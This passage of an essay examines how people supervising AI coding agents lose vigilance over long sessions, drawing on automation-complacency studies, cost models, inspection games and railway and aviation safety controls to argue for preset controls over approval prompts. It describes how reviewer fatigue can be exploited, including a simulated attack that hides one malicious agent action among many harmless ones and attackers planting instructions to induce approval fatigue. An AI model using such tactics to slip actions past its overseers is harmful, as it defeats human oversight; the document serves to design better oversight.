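Without feedback, the developer might still rely on a sense that something is off. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School studied how people's confidence responds to AI advice that is sometimes wrong. They introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the whole.

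Their three experiments used seven puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the first, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm.

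The chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Because it was wrong about half the time, their accuracy across all the puzzles was about 51%, only five or six points higher than that of people working alone. Their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. People who received more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. Still, an answer rated ten points higher had 22% better odds of being correct. Some participants also earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed it more often than not. Shaw and Nave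 introduced the payment and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped.

The experiments used seven puzzles, a much shorter task than answering ninety approval prompts, and measured how sure people were of their answers, not whether they knew that they had deferred to the chatbot. Someone can know that she took the chatbot's word and be confident for that reason. The results are therefore good evidence that feeling sure is a poor sign of having checked, but weaker evidence that people do not know when they have stopped checking. In *Cognitive Surrender*, Osmani (2026) applies the idea to software engineers who use coding agents and writes that most of them pass from offloading to surrender without noticing. This may well be true, but surveys of engineers cannot confirm it, because people cannot report lapses they did not notice.

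### Still feeling in charge

The developer might also feel less in control as the agent takes over. In 2012, Bruno Berberian and colleagues tested this with a simulated flying task in which a computer did varying amounts of the work of avoiding other aircraft. Participants reported how much control they felt. They also estimated the short delay between an action and its result, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel they caused the result. By both measures, people felt less responsible for what happened as the automation increased.

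This is evidence that people can notice losing control, but the participants were comparing arrangements that plainly differed, since at some levels the computer did things they had done themselves at others. During drift, the arrangement stays the same. The developer clicks to release the command at half past four just as she did at nine, so she has good reason to feel that she made it happen. Fatigue might strengthen that feeling. Hon and Poh (2016), in *Sleep deprivation produces feelings of vicarious agency*, report that people short of sleep can feel responsible for actions that somebody else performed.

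Supervisors who feel in charge are also partly right. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to classify who made each decision. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The developer chose the goal and the order of the steps, so she may feel in charge of the whole session, although the agent mostly chose which command to run against which table. Expertise may widen this gap. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a novice, so the expert has far more to read.

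### What people do notice

People can get better at monitoring themselves. *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering* (Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler, 2015) reports that readers caught more of their own wandering thoughts when they were offered rewards for doing so. People who train themselves to keep an accurate count of their breaths also report less mind wandering afterwards. Robison and colleagues also describe research in which soldiers learned to spot improvised bombs with feedback on their performance. The soldiers later did better than others on a test without feedback, but they still got worse as the test went on.

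The strongest evidence on the other side comes from real work with agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically than beginners but also interrupt more. If they had stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less. The paper interprets this as a sign that they are still actively monitoring the agent.

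Anthropic used Claude to sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, as an active supervisor would. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already got enough help to continue alone. An impatient person might interrupt for either of those last two reasons without reading anything. Experienced users let about 91% of turns, or stretches of work by the agent, run without interruption, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that they do not step in much more often than beginners. Anthropic does not report how many harmful actions they failed to interrupt, so the share they catch is unknown.

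The study also compares people at different levels of experience, whereas drift can happen within a single day. A user might interrupt more in her seven-hundredth session than in her tenth and still check less in the afternoon than in the morning. Drift is also by definition unchosen, unlike turning on automatic approval, which she knowingly decides to do.

### How far to trust the feeling of being alert

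Supervisors can sometimes detect drift. People catch some of their lapses, their confidence is somewhat informative, and they can feel severe tiredness coming on. The claim that they cannot detect drift *reliably* is much better supported than the claim that they cannot detect it at all. The evidence is strongest for brief lapses of attention and for people who have slept too little for many days. It is indirect for a supervisor who drifts over one afternoon with an agent. The missing experiment would ask supervisors at intervals how carefully they were checking and compare their answers with how many dangerous commands they stopped. Until someone runs it, the claim is a reasonable inference from several neighbouring fields, none of which fits the developer's situation perfectly.

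The inference is strong enough to rule out relying on "stop when you feel tired" as a trigger. The feeling can level off while performance keeps falling. The rule also requires the supervisor to ask herself how she feels, which takes some of the attention she is short of, and it lets her decide what counts as tired when she badly wants to finish. More fundamentally, a supervisor whose checking has declined through habituation or expectation may not feel tired at all.

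If the developer feels exhausted at three o'clock, she should stop, but feeling fine tells her little about how well she is checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. The training can help only when there is a sign to recognise and the supervisor is looking for it. With rotation, a fresh supervisor takes over at three o'clock however the first one feels.

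## Deciding which actions to bind in advance

A developer who cannot rely on feeling alert has to choose which actions to bind in advance, because each rule removes an option she may need later. One could object that this choice is unnecessary because a sensible person should check less as a session goes on. On this view, ninety harmless commands are evidence that the next one is harmless too.

### When checking less is rational

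Suppose the developer starts with no idea how often the agent does harm, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. If she then sees n actions and all of them are harmless, the expected chance that the next one is harmful is

1/(n + 2).

This estimate is one half before the agent has done anything, about 8% after ten actions and about 1% after 100. One half is a very pessimistic starting point. Someone who had used the agent before would start much lower and have even less reason to check.

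Whether 1% is low enough depends on how much damage the command could do. Suppose reading a command properly takes half a minute of the developer's time, worth 50 cents, and always reveals any harm. After 100 harmless commands, reading one that could do $5 of damage is worth about 5 cents, so she is right to skip it. Reading one that could do $50,000 of damage is worth about $490. She would have to see about 100,000 harmless commands before it made sense to skip that one.

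The formula also applies only if the next action is of the same kind as the earlier ones. Commands that copied rows between databases show little about how the agent handles deletions. If the developer has seen only one deletion all day, and refused it, she has no favourable evidence about the next. The earlier actions must also have been harmless. A command that she approved without reading counts as harmless only if any damage would have shown by now, and it could take weeks for anyone to notice a deleted table.

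*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how long a person should spend checking an AI-written draft. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes R minutes, while missing it uses up c minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts with an error is above κ/(c − R). In Lijo's example, κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes per draft if 10% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do.

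So a worker whose AI improves should check less and at some point stop, though it is harder to know when she has reached that point. By the uniform-prior formula, the expected error rate falls to Lijo's threshold after 116 clean drafts. Lijo asks for 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold, which takes 352 checked drafts from the same kind of task, all of them clean. The stricter standard makes sense because underestimating the error rate can waste more time than overestimating it. When errors are common enough, a worker who underestimates their rate by a factor of ten loses 33.5 minutes per draft in this example, including the time lost to escaped errors, while one who overestimates it by the same factor loses about 7 minutes.

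Lijo also tested the model on an AI reviewer that checked draft briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. A tired person may behave differently from this one AI model, which was given explicit costs.

People who review AI-written code check less as they gain experience, though it is hard to tell whether they are right to do so. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written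 pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. In Lijo's model, however, a rational worker who learns that errors are rarer inspects less, so the data fit either explanation. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality.

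*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* gives some evidence against the objection.

Its model calculates how often people in a flight simulation should look at an automated task. The best rate was the same however reliable the automation was, yet people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a costlier way. That conflicts with Lijo's result and suggests the answer depends heavily on the costs each model assumes.

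Checking less can also be rational for the person checking, even when it is bad for whoever bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. In its example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. The institution also counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost. So even a worker who is neither tired nor biased may stop verifying when the institution would want her to continue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also calls shallow review rational when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, so clicking "allow" may have been rational for them.

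The objection holds for low-stakes, familiar actions that are easy to undo, but not for high-stakes actions or kinds of action that the supervisor has hardly seen. A developer who wants to skip the low-stakes commands and read the high-stakes ones has to look at each command to find out which it is. She can avoid this by sorting actions into kinds in the morning and having the software apply her decision.

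### A rule for replacing the prompt

For each kind of action, the developer can compare the harm that a preset control would prevent with the harmless work that it would hold up. A false stop is a harmless action that the control blocks. The control should replace the approval prompt when

p × L × (device catch rate − human catch rate) > (1 − p) × f × K,

where p is the chance that an action of this kind is harmful, L is the loss if it is, f is the share of harmless actions that the control blocks, and K is the cost of each false stop. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* describes a similar expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures.

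In an illustrative case, one deletion in a thousand is harmful and would cost $50,000. The control catches 89% of harmful deletions and the supervisor 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment after 50 or more prompts. The control also blocks 0.4% of harmless deletions, at $20 each. The left side is 0.001 × $50,000 × (0.89 − 0.05) = $42 per deletion, and the right side is 0.999 × 0.004 × $20, or about 8 cents, so the developer should use the control.

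If the loss is only $5, the left side falls to 0.4 cents and the control isn't worth having. Neither is the prompt, because a supervisor who catches 5% of such actions prevents only 0.025 cents of damage per prompt. The agent should go ahead without either. With these numbers, the control becomes worth having at a loss of about $95.

Nobody knows p very well, but for large losses the decision hardly depends on it. For a $50,000 loss, the control is worth its cost unless fewer than about one in 525,000 deletions is harmful. A developer who started from the uniform prior would need to see more than half a million harmless deletions to estimate a rate that low. The decision doesn't depend much on tiredness either. If the supervisor stayed as sharp as Anthropic's testers were early in their sessions, and caught 17% of harmful deletions, the left side would still be $36.

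The cost of false stops can matter more. Suppose the developer's rule is to hold every deletion until the next morning. The rule stops all the harmless deletions too, so f is 1. If she then catches every harmful deletion when she reviews them, the rule prevents $47.50 of expected loss per deletion and is worth using if a night's delay costs less than that. If she catches only 17% of the harmful ones, it prevents $6 per deletion. If a held deletion halts the whole migration at a cost of $500, the rule costs more than it saves in either case, and she needs a control that stops fewer harmless deletions.

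She can also reduce L instead of binding the action. A tested backup might turn a $50,000 loss into $50 of work to restore the table. The left side would then be about 4 cents, less than the 8 cents that false stops cost. A backup can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, however. If the company could not survive the loss, averages are a poor guide, and she should bind the action even if the calculation slightly favors leaving it unbound.

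The rule leaves out the time people spend reading prompts and the harmless actions they refuse. Counting either would favour the control. The rule also assumes that the control replaces the prompt, although a supervisor could keep both. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its experiment, however, testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding their judgement would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. In the $50,000 example, that is worth about 28 cents per deletion, less than the 50 cents it costs to read the prompt. The supervisor's review would be worth more if she read more carefully, which she might do if she had fewer prompts to answer.

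### Asking for fewer decisions

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating human attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. It adds that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

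In another illustrative example, an agent takes 200 actions in a day, four of them harmful, with one in each batch of fifty. The supervisor catches 17% of harmful actions in the first fifty prompts and 5% after that. If the software prompts her for all 200 actions, she catches an average of 0.32 harmful ones (0.17 + 3 × 0.05). If it prompts her for only 30, including three of the harmful ones, her average rises to 0.51 (3 × 0.17), even though the fourth runs without her seeing it.

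The improvement depends on choosing the right 30 actions. If they include two of the harmful ones, she catches an average of 0.34 harmful actions, which is hardly better than before. If the software picks the 30 at random, they will include an average of 0.6 harmful actions, and she will catch about 0.1. The example also assumes that only the number of prompts tires her. If long hours tire her too, she will catch fewer than 17% of the harmful actions that come late in the day. On the other hand, one prompt in ten would now be harmful instead of one in fifty, which should raise her catch rate.

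Even 0.51 out of four is poor. A control that catches 89% would stop 2.67 of the three harmful actions among the 30. Cutting the number of prompts makes a supervisor somewhat better, but not good enough to protect something worth $50,000.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who tires. No people took part. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

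r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent and labelled 83 of them dangerous. Many of the 125 were chosen because they were hard to judge. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model scored each action for risk. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Turan then varied the threshold to find the setting that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

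| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Share of actions reviewed at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, sending everything to the reviewer is worse than letting some actions run unreviewed. Turan counts allowing the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a needless interruption, so by that weighting it would be best to review almost everything if the reviewer never tired.

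Turan says that the result follows from the assumption that reliability falls with load. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, although Anthropic's testers were far from perfect, and it leaves out recovery after a break. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how real supervisors perform. The simulation does show that the best number of prompts can be well below the maximum if people tire in roughly this way.

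Estimating p is also difficult. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, their agreement was only moderate. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. A supervisor who sets a control has to decide which reviewer's standard to apply, preferably before the agent is waiting for an answer.

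An attacker could exploit a reviewer who tires by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this attack on a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either setting.

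### When the other side responds to checking

The calculations so far treat harmful actions as accidents that happen at a fixed rate. In an inspection game, the inspected party chooses whether to break a rule, knowing that an inspector might check. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications of these games in arms control, auditing and environmental surveillance.

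Suppose the inspector loses 1 by checking, 10 from an undetected violation and 2 from a detected one. The violator gains 4 if undetected and loses 6 if caught. Each cell below gives the inspector's payoff, then the violator's.

| | Other party complies | Other party violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −1, 0 | −3, −6 |
| Inspector does not check | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |

In equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If the inspector always checked, the other party would always comply and the checks would be wasted, but if the inspector never checked, the other party would always violate. The inspector checks 40% of the time, so the other party's expected payoff from a violation is (0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 6) = 0. The other party violates one time in eight, which gives the inspector an average payoff of −1.25 whether or not it checks.

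If the inspector is instead bound to check 41% of the time and the other party knows this, a violation has a slightly negative expected payoff. The other party therefore complies, and checking is the inspector's only loss. The inspector's payoff is about −0.4, a loss about a third as large as before, with almost exactly the same rate of checking. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in the equilibrium without commitment.

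A bound inspector will still want to skip checks. Once the other party complies, each check lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so on any given afternoon the inspector does better by skipping it. But if the other party expects this, it will start committing violations again. The inspector gains only if something other than their own inclination decides when to check, such as software that picks 41% of actions at random and holds them.

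Harsher penalties are no substitute for binding the inspector in advance. If the violator's loss rises from 6 to 16, an inspector who is not bound checks half as often, violations stay at one in eight, and the inspector's payoff stays at −1.25. A bound inspector can now deter violations by checking just over 20% of the time, which improves the payoff to about −0.2. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, describe the same tension between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it: stronger penalties deter the solver but weaken the auditor's incentive to check.

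An inspector may also be able to make only a few checks. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) works out how to distribute them over time when the other party can count them. Suppose the inspector has one check for four hours, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. The inspector should use the check in the first hour with probability 1/5. If it is still unused, the probability rises to 1/4 in the second hour, 1/3 in the third, and 1 in the fourth. When the inspector is committed to this schedule, the other party complies for as long as the check remains unused. If a supervisor uses up all her careful attention by ten in the morning, anyone who has noticed can exploit its absence for the rest of the day.

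All of this requires the overseen party to respond to inspection, and an AI agent may not. The solver in Agarwal and colleagues' work responds because training adjusts it after each round, and they stress that they do not mean the model consciously reasons about rewards. The developer's agent is not in training while it moves her records, so holding 41% of its commands will probably not make it more careful. In that case, the checks help only by catching harmful commands. With the payoffs above, checking an agent that does harm at a fixed rate is worthwhile only if that rate is above one in eight.

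The theory applies better to an outsider who plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent will read, because such a person can respond to how supervisors behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to induce approval fatigue. An attacker who knows that supervisors check less after fifty prompts can wait until then to act, but waiting doesn't help against a control that holds actions at random all day.

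### How much freedom to leave

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how much freedom people should leave to a later self who will be better informed but also tempted. In their model, a person divides a sum between spending now and saving. She learns how urgently she needs the money only when it is time to choose, and by then she gives too little weight to the future. With full freedom she would save too little, but a plan fixed in advance can't adjust to her need. They study a compromise in which she must save some minimum and may otherwise do as she likes.

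A minimum on saving works because the later self, when her need is near the top of its range, wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve of in any circumstances. The earlier self therefore loses nothing by ruling out that much spending in advance.

Suppose the sum is $100, and every doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction. The later self gives savings 2/3 of the weight that the earlier self does, and her need for money now, relative to an average of 1, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. With full freedom, she saves between $31 and $57, depending on her need. The best fixed plan saves $50. The best minimum for savings is about $47, which leaves her free to save up to $57 when her need is low. The earlier self prefers the minimum to the fixed plan, and the fixed plan to full freedom.

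A minimum is not always the best rule. Amador and colleagues show that it is the whole solution only under a condition on how need varies. Writing F(θ) for the chance that need is at most θ, f(θ) for its probability density and β for the weight on the future, the quantity

F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ)

must not fall as θ rises, up to the level of need at which the minimum starts to bind. Roughly, greater need must not become rarer too abruptly. The condition holds in the example, and for almost any pattern of need when temptation is weak. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the paper's other results. They showed that the best rule can include what economists call money burning, which means leaving an option open but making it wasteful to use.

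A supervisor's equivalent of a minimum is a level of protection that she cannot go below in the afternoon, though she can check more. The software might hold every deletion of a protected table and let her decide how closely to read everything else. The equivalent of money burning would be a compulsory ten-minute wait before an unusual deletion, which wastes time when the deletion is right.

The analogy is imperfect. In the model, freedom is valuable because the later self knows something the earlier self did not. A supervisor who has stopped reading the commands may know little more at half past four than she did at nine, in which case she gives up less by binding herself. But she may still have learned something important, such as that a customer has asked the company to erase their records.

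The other difference is that much of what matters about an agent's action can be verified. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outside party could verify a person's need, she could make a contract that depended on it and would face no trade-off. Nobody can verify how badly someone wants to spend money, but software can check whether a command deletes a table, whether the table is on the protected list and whether a backup from the past hour exists. The developer can therefore write a rule that holds only deletions without a recent backup, which gives up much less freedom than holding them all. She can't foresee every case, just as the fiscal constitutions that Halac and Yared study can't prescribe a policy for every shock. Software also can't check whether a deletion is the one she intended unless she wrote that down in the morning.

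## Choosing what sets off a control

The developer's software could hold a deletion when a backup is missing. It could also stop the agent when she leaves her desk, when she fails to answer a question, after two hours of work, or whenever a random number falls below some value. These triggers differ in how much they depend on her. To stop the agent when she leaves, the software needs a reliable way to detect whether she is there, whereas stopping it at noon requires only a clock. Railways, air forces and hospitals have tried most of these kinds of trigger on people who were tired, distracted or ill, and their records show how each kind tends to fail.

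### Detecting that someone is there

A dead man's pedal stops a train if the driver releases it. On the Tangara trains that entered service around Sydney in 1988, the driver had to hold a foot pedal in a middle position. Too much or too little pressure cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. A driver could instead keep a handle on the power controller twisted.

The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* explains how this arrangement failed on 31 January 2003. Soon after a Tangara train left Waterfall station with 47 passengers, its driver very probably became incapacitated with the controller at full power. Railway Gazette reported that he had suffered a cardiac arrest. The train reached about 117 km/h on a curve with a 60 km/h limit, overturned and hit a rock cutting. The driver and six passengers died.

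The pedal worked, but the weight of the driver's legs could hold it in position. He weighed about 118 kg, and when police volunteers of the same build acted unconscious in a simulator, their legs kept the pedal set without any effort. Investigators measured the pedals on six trains and found that it took 84 to 96 newtons to press one into position, but it stayed there until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A limp leg could therefore hold the pedal in position even though it might not have been heavy enough to press it there.

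An instructor had reported the problem in November 1988, and in 1991 the manufacturer conceded that it was theoretically possible with a driver over 115 kg. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, had also noted in an earlier inquiry that the weight of a lower leg could hold such a pedal down. The railway did not fix the problem, and other safeguards came to depend on the pedal. The medical standards for drivers assumed that it could not fail. The railway also counted on the guard at the other end of the train, but guards were not trained to recognise a speeding train, and the guard did not brake either.

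Some healthy drivers defeated the pedal by wedging a flagstick between it and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 cars they sampled at random, although maintenance workers may have made some of the marks. Drivers had complained of something like repetitive strain injury from the system, so discomfort may have been one motive.

For someone supervising an agent, the equivalent of the pedal is software that pauses the agent after ten minutes without a keystroke or click. It is easy to add and worth having because it stops an agent whose supervisor has gone home or fallen asleep. It would not have helped the developer at half past four, who was at her desk and clicking "allow" every few minutes. The Tangara pedal had the same limitation, since its designers did not intend it to detect lapses of attention.

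### Asking for a response

A vigilance control requires the driver to do something at intervals. If the driver does nothing, it typically shows a light, sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes. In modern versions, the interval depends on the train's speed, and ordinary use of the controls can count as a response. Tangara trains had no such device. A study for the official inquiry concluded that one would have prevented the Waterfall accident, in which about 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the signal near the curve. The NSW Ministry of Transport still would not treat it as a complete substitute for the pedal, because on other stretches of track a train could reach a dangerous speed before the control applied the brakes.

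A driver can also learn to respond without thinking. Britain's Automatic Warning System sounds the same horn in the cab whether a train is approaching a caution signal or a red one, and brakes the train unless the driver promptly presses a button. On a busy line, a driver may hear the horn many times an hour. Drivers have cancelled it and then passed the red signal it was warning them about. The ATSB also doubted that vigilance controls would work as well on metropolitan lines, because of the dense traffic and the drivers' workload.

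Drivers of partly automated cars adapt in a similar way. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla for about a month. The car's Autopilot system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road, and a warning appears if the system detects no hands on the wheel. Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off nearly 3,900 warnings. They usually ended each warning within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. As they learned how the warnings worked, they more often looked away or did something else just before and after one. The IIHS researchers cautioned that a nudge does not mean the driver is paying attention.

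An approval prompt is a control of this kind. The agent waits until the supervisor responds, so the prompt works well when she is away but badly when she approves by reflex. Approving by habit is also more dangerous than pressing a train's vigilance button by habit. The driver's press only keeps the train moving as before, but the supervisor's click lets the agent run a specific command that she has not read.

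### Recording a view first

A supervisor cannot answer by reflex if the answer differs each time and the screen doesn't show it. One way to arrange this is to require her to record what she thinks should happen before she sees the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for agents because it prevents anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. It also leaves a record that somebody can check later.

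The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos with 199 online participants. They chose which ingredient of a meal to replace in order to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw the advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make a choice before seeing it, which they could then revise. These three groups followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it straight away. The main comparison pooled the three groups, so it does not show how much of the reduction came from deciding first. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so supervisors will probably want to turn such a control off.

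A later study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of answering before seeing the AI's findings. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, either seeing its findings from the start or recording their own provisional findings first. Those who answered first took no longer, and they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first seems to make people hold on to their own view, which is useful only if their judgment is good.

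The developer's judgement was good at nine in the morning, but by half past four she might type a guess and then defend it. The participants in these studies had not been supervising anything for hours, so there is little evidence on how the method works with tired people. She could reduce the risk by listing in the morning which tables the agent should delete and having the software compare each deletion with the list. If she can't list them in advance, the software could hide the command, ask her which table the next deletion should affect, and hold the command if her answer doesn't match, so that the check doesn't depend on her noticing a difference. Answering for all ninety prompts, at 20 seconds each, would take half an hour, and by the fiftieth she would probably be copying names from the agent's plan. Answering only for the day's three or four deletions would take about a minute.

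### What automatic execution adds

All of these controls make a supervisor do something, and some also remind her of a plan. She might reasonably ask why a reminder isn't enough. If she decided in the morning to read every deletion, the software could show her that plan when a deletion comes up and let her choose whether to follow it.

*The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect* (Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy, 2017) compared the two approaches in a laboratory market. The disposition effect is investors' tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Six assets each rose by 6% or fell by 5% every round, and each had its own fixed chance of rising, which the participants did not know. The tendency was a mistake in this market because an asset that had fallen a lot probably had a low chance of rising.

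The 72 participants traded in one of three ways. Some could buy and sell only by hand. Others chose a price above and a price below the current one whenever they bought an asset, and the software sold the asset as soon as it reached either. The rest chose two prices in the same way, but the software only told them when the asset reached one, and they had to decide whether to sell.

Fischbacher and colleagues measured reluctance to take losses by counting, in each round, every unit a participant held at less than its purchase price as an opportunity to sell at a loss. Participants trading by hand took 5.9% of these opportunities, those with reminders took 5.0%, and those with automatic orders took 25.2%. All three groups took 14% to 15% of their opportunities to sell at a gain. Thinking about limits in advance and being reminded of them at the right moment had no detectable effect on how often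 participants sold at a loss, but automatic selling had a large effect.

The automatic orders were also easy to undo. Participants could change their limits in any round, or immediately buy back an asset at its sale price with no fee, but they generally did neither. On Bryan and colleagues' scale, this is a soft device. It worked because participants who did nothing followed the plan, whereas those in the reminder group had to act to follow it.

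The main comparison had only 22 people per group, and the reminder group took part in a separate session. Seven of the 22 people who could use automatic orders set no limits, and these seven also showed a smaller disposition effect than the people trading by hand. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that some of the gap between the groups may be chance.

The experiment was also about temptation, whereas the developer is mainly tired. A reminder might help her more than it helped the investors, if she took it in. But she has been dismissing messages all afternoon, and every approval prompt was already a reminder to read the command. Automatic execution works against both temptation and tiredness because it doesn't depend on willingness or attention.

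### Triggers that depend on the system's condition

Automatic train protection depends on the condition of the train and not on that of the driver. An on-board computer receives the speed limit ahead and the distance to it, works out the highest speed from which the train could still slow down in time, and applies the brakes if the train is going faster. If the brakes can take off a metres per second every second, the highest safe speed at a distance d before a limit of v is

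√(v² + 2ad).

If a train can brake at 0.8 metres per second squared and a curve's limit is 60 km/h, the train may be doing 118 km/h at 500 metres from the curve, but only 88 km/h at 200 metres. A system that enforces these speeds could have slowed the train at Waterfall if its data included the curve's limit, whether the driver was unconscious, asleep or resting his feet while a flagstick held the pedal. The US National Transportation Safety Board has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969, with over 300 deaths, that it believes such equipment would have prevented. The count relies on investigators' judgement about what would have happened, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it credible.

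The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same idea to fighter aircraft. It combines the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map, predicts where the aircraft is heading, and pulls it up if a crash is imminent. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35 version first prompts the pilot, takes temporary control if the pilot doesn't respond, and then hands control back. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system.

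The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says it waits until "the last instant" to take over. Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a control that intervened early would constantly interrupt them. By the last instant, a pilot who was still in command would already have pulled up. The engineers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. A late trigger produces few false stops, but it leaves no margin for an error in the map or the prediction.

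In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system carried out 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. According to Air Force Reserve Command, one of them was a trainee who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. He could not respond when his instructor radioed him to recover, but the system pulled the aircraft up automatically and saved him.

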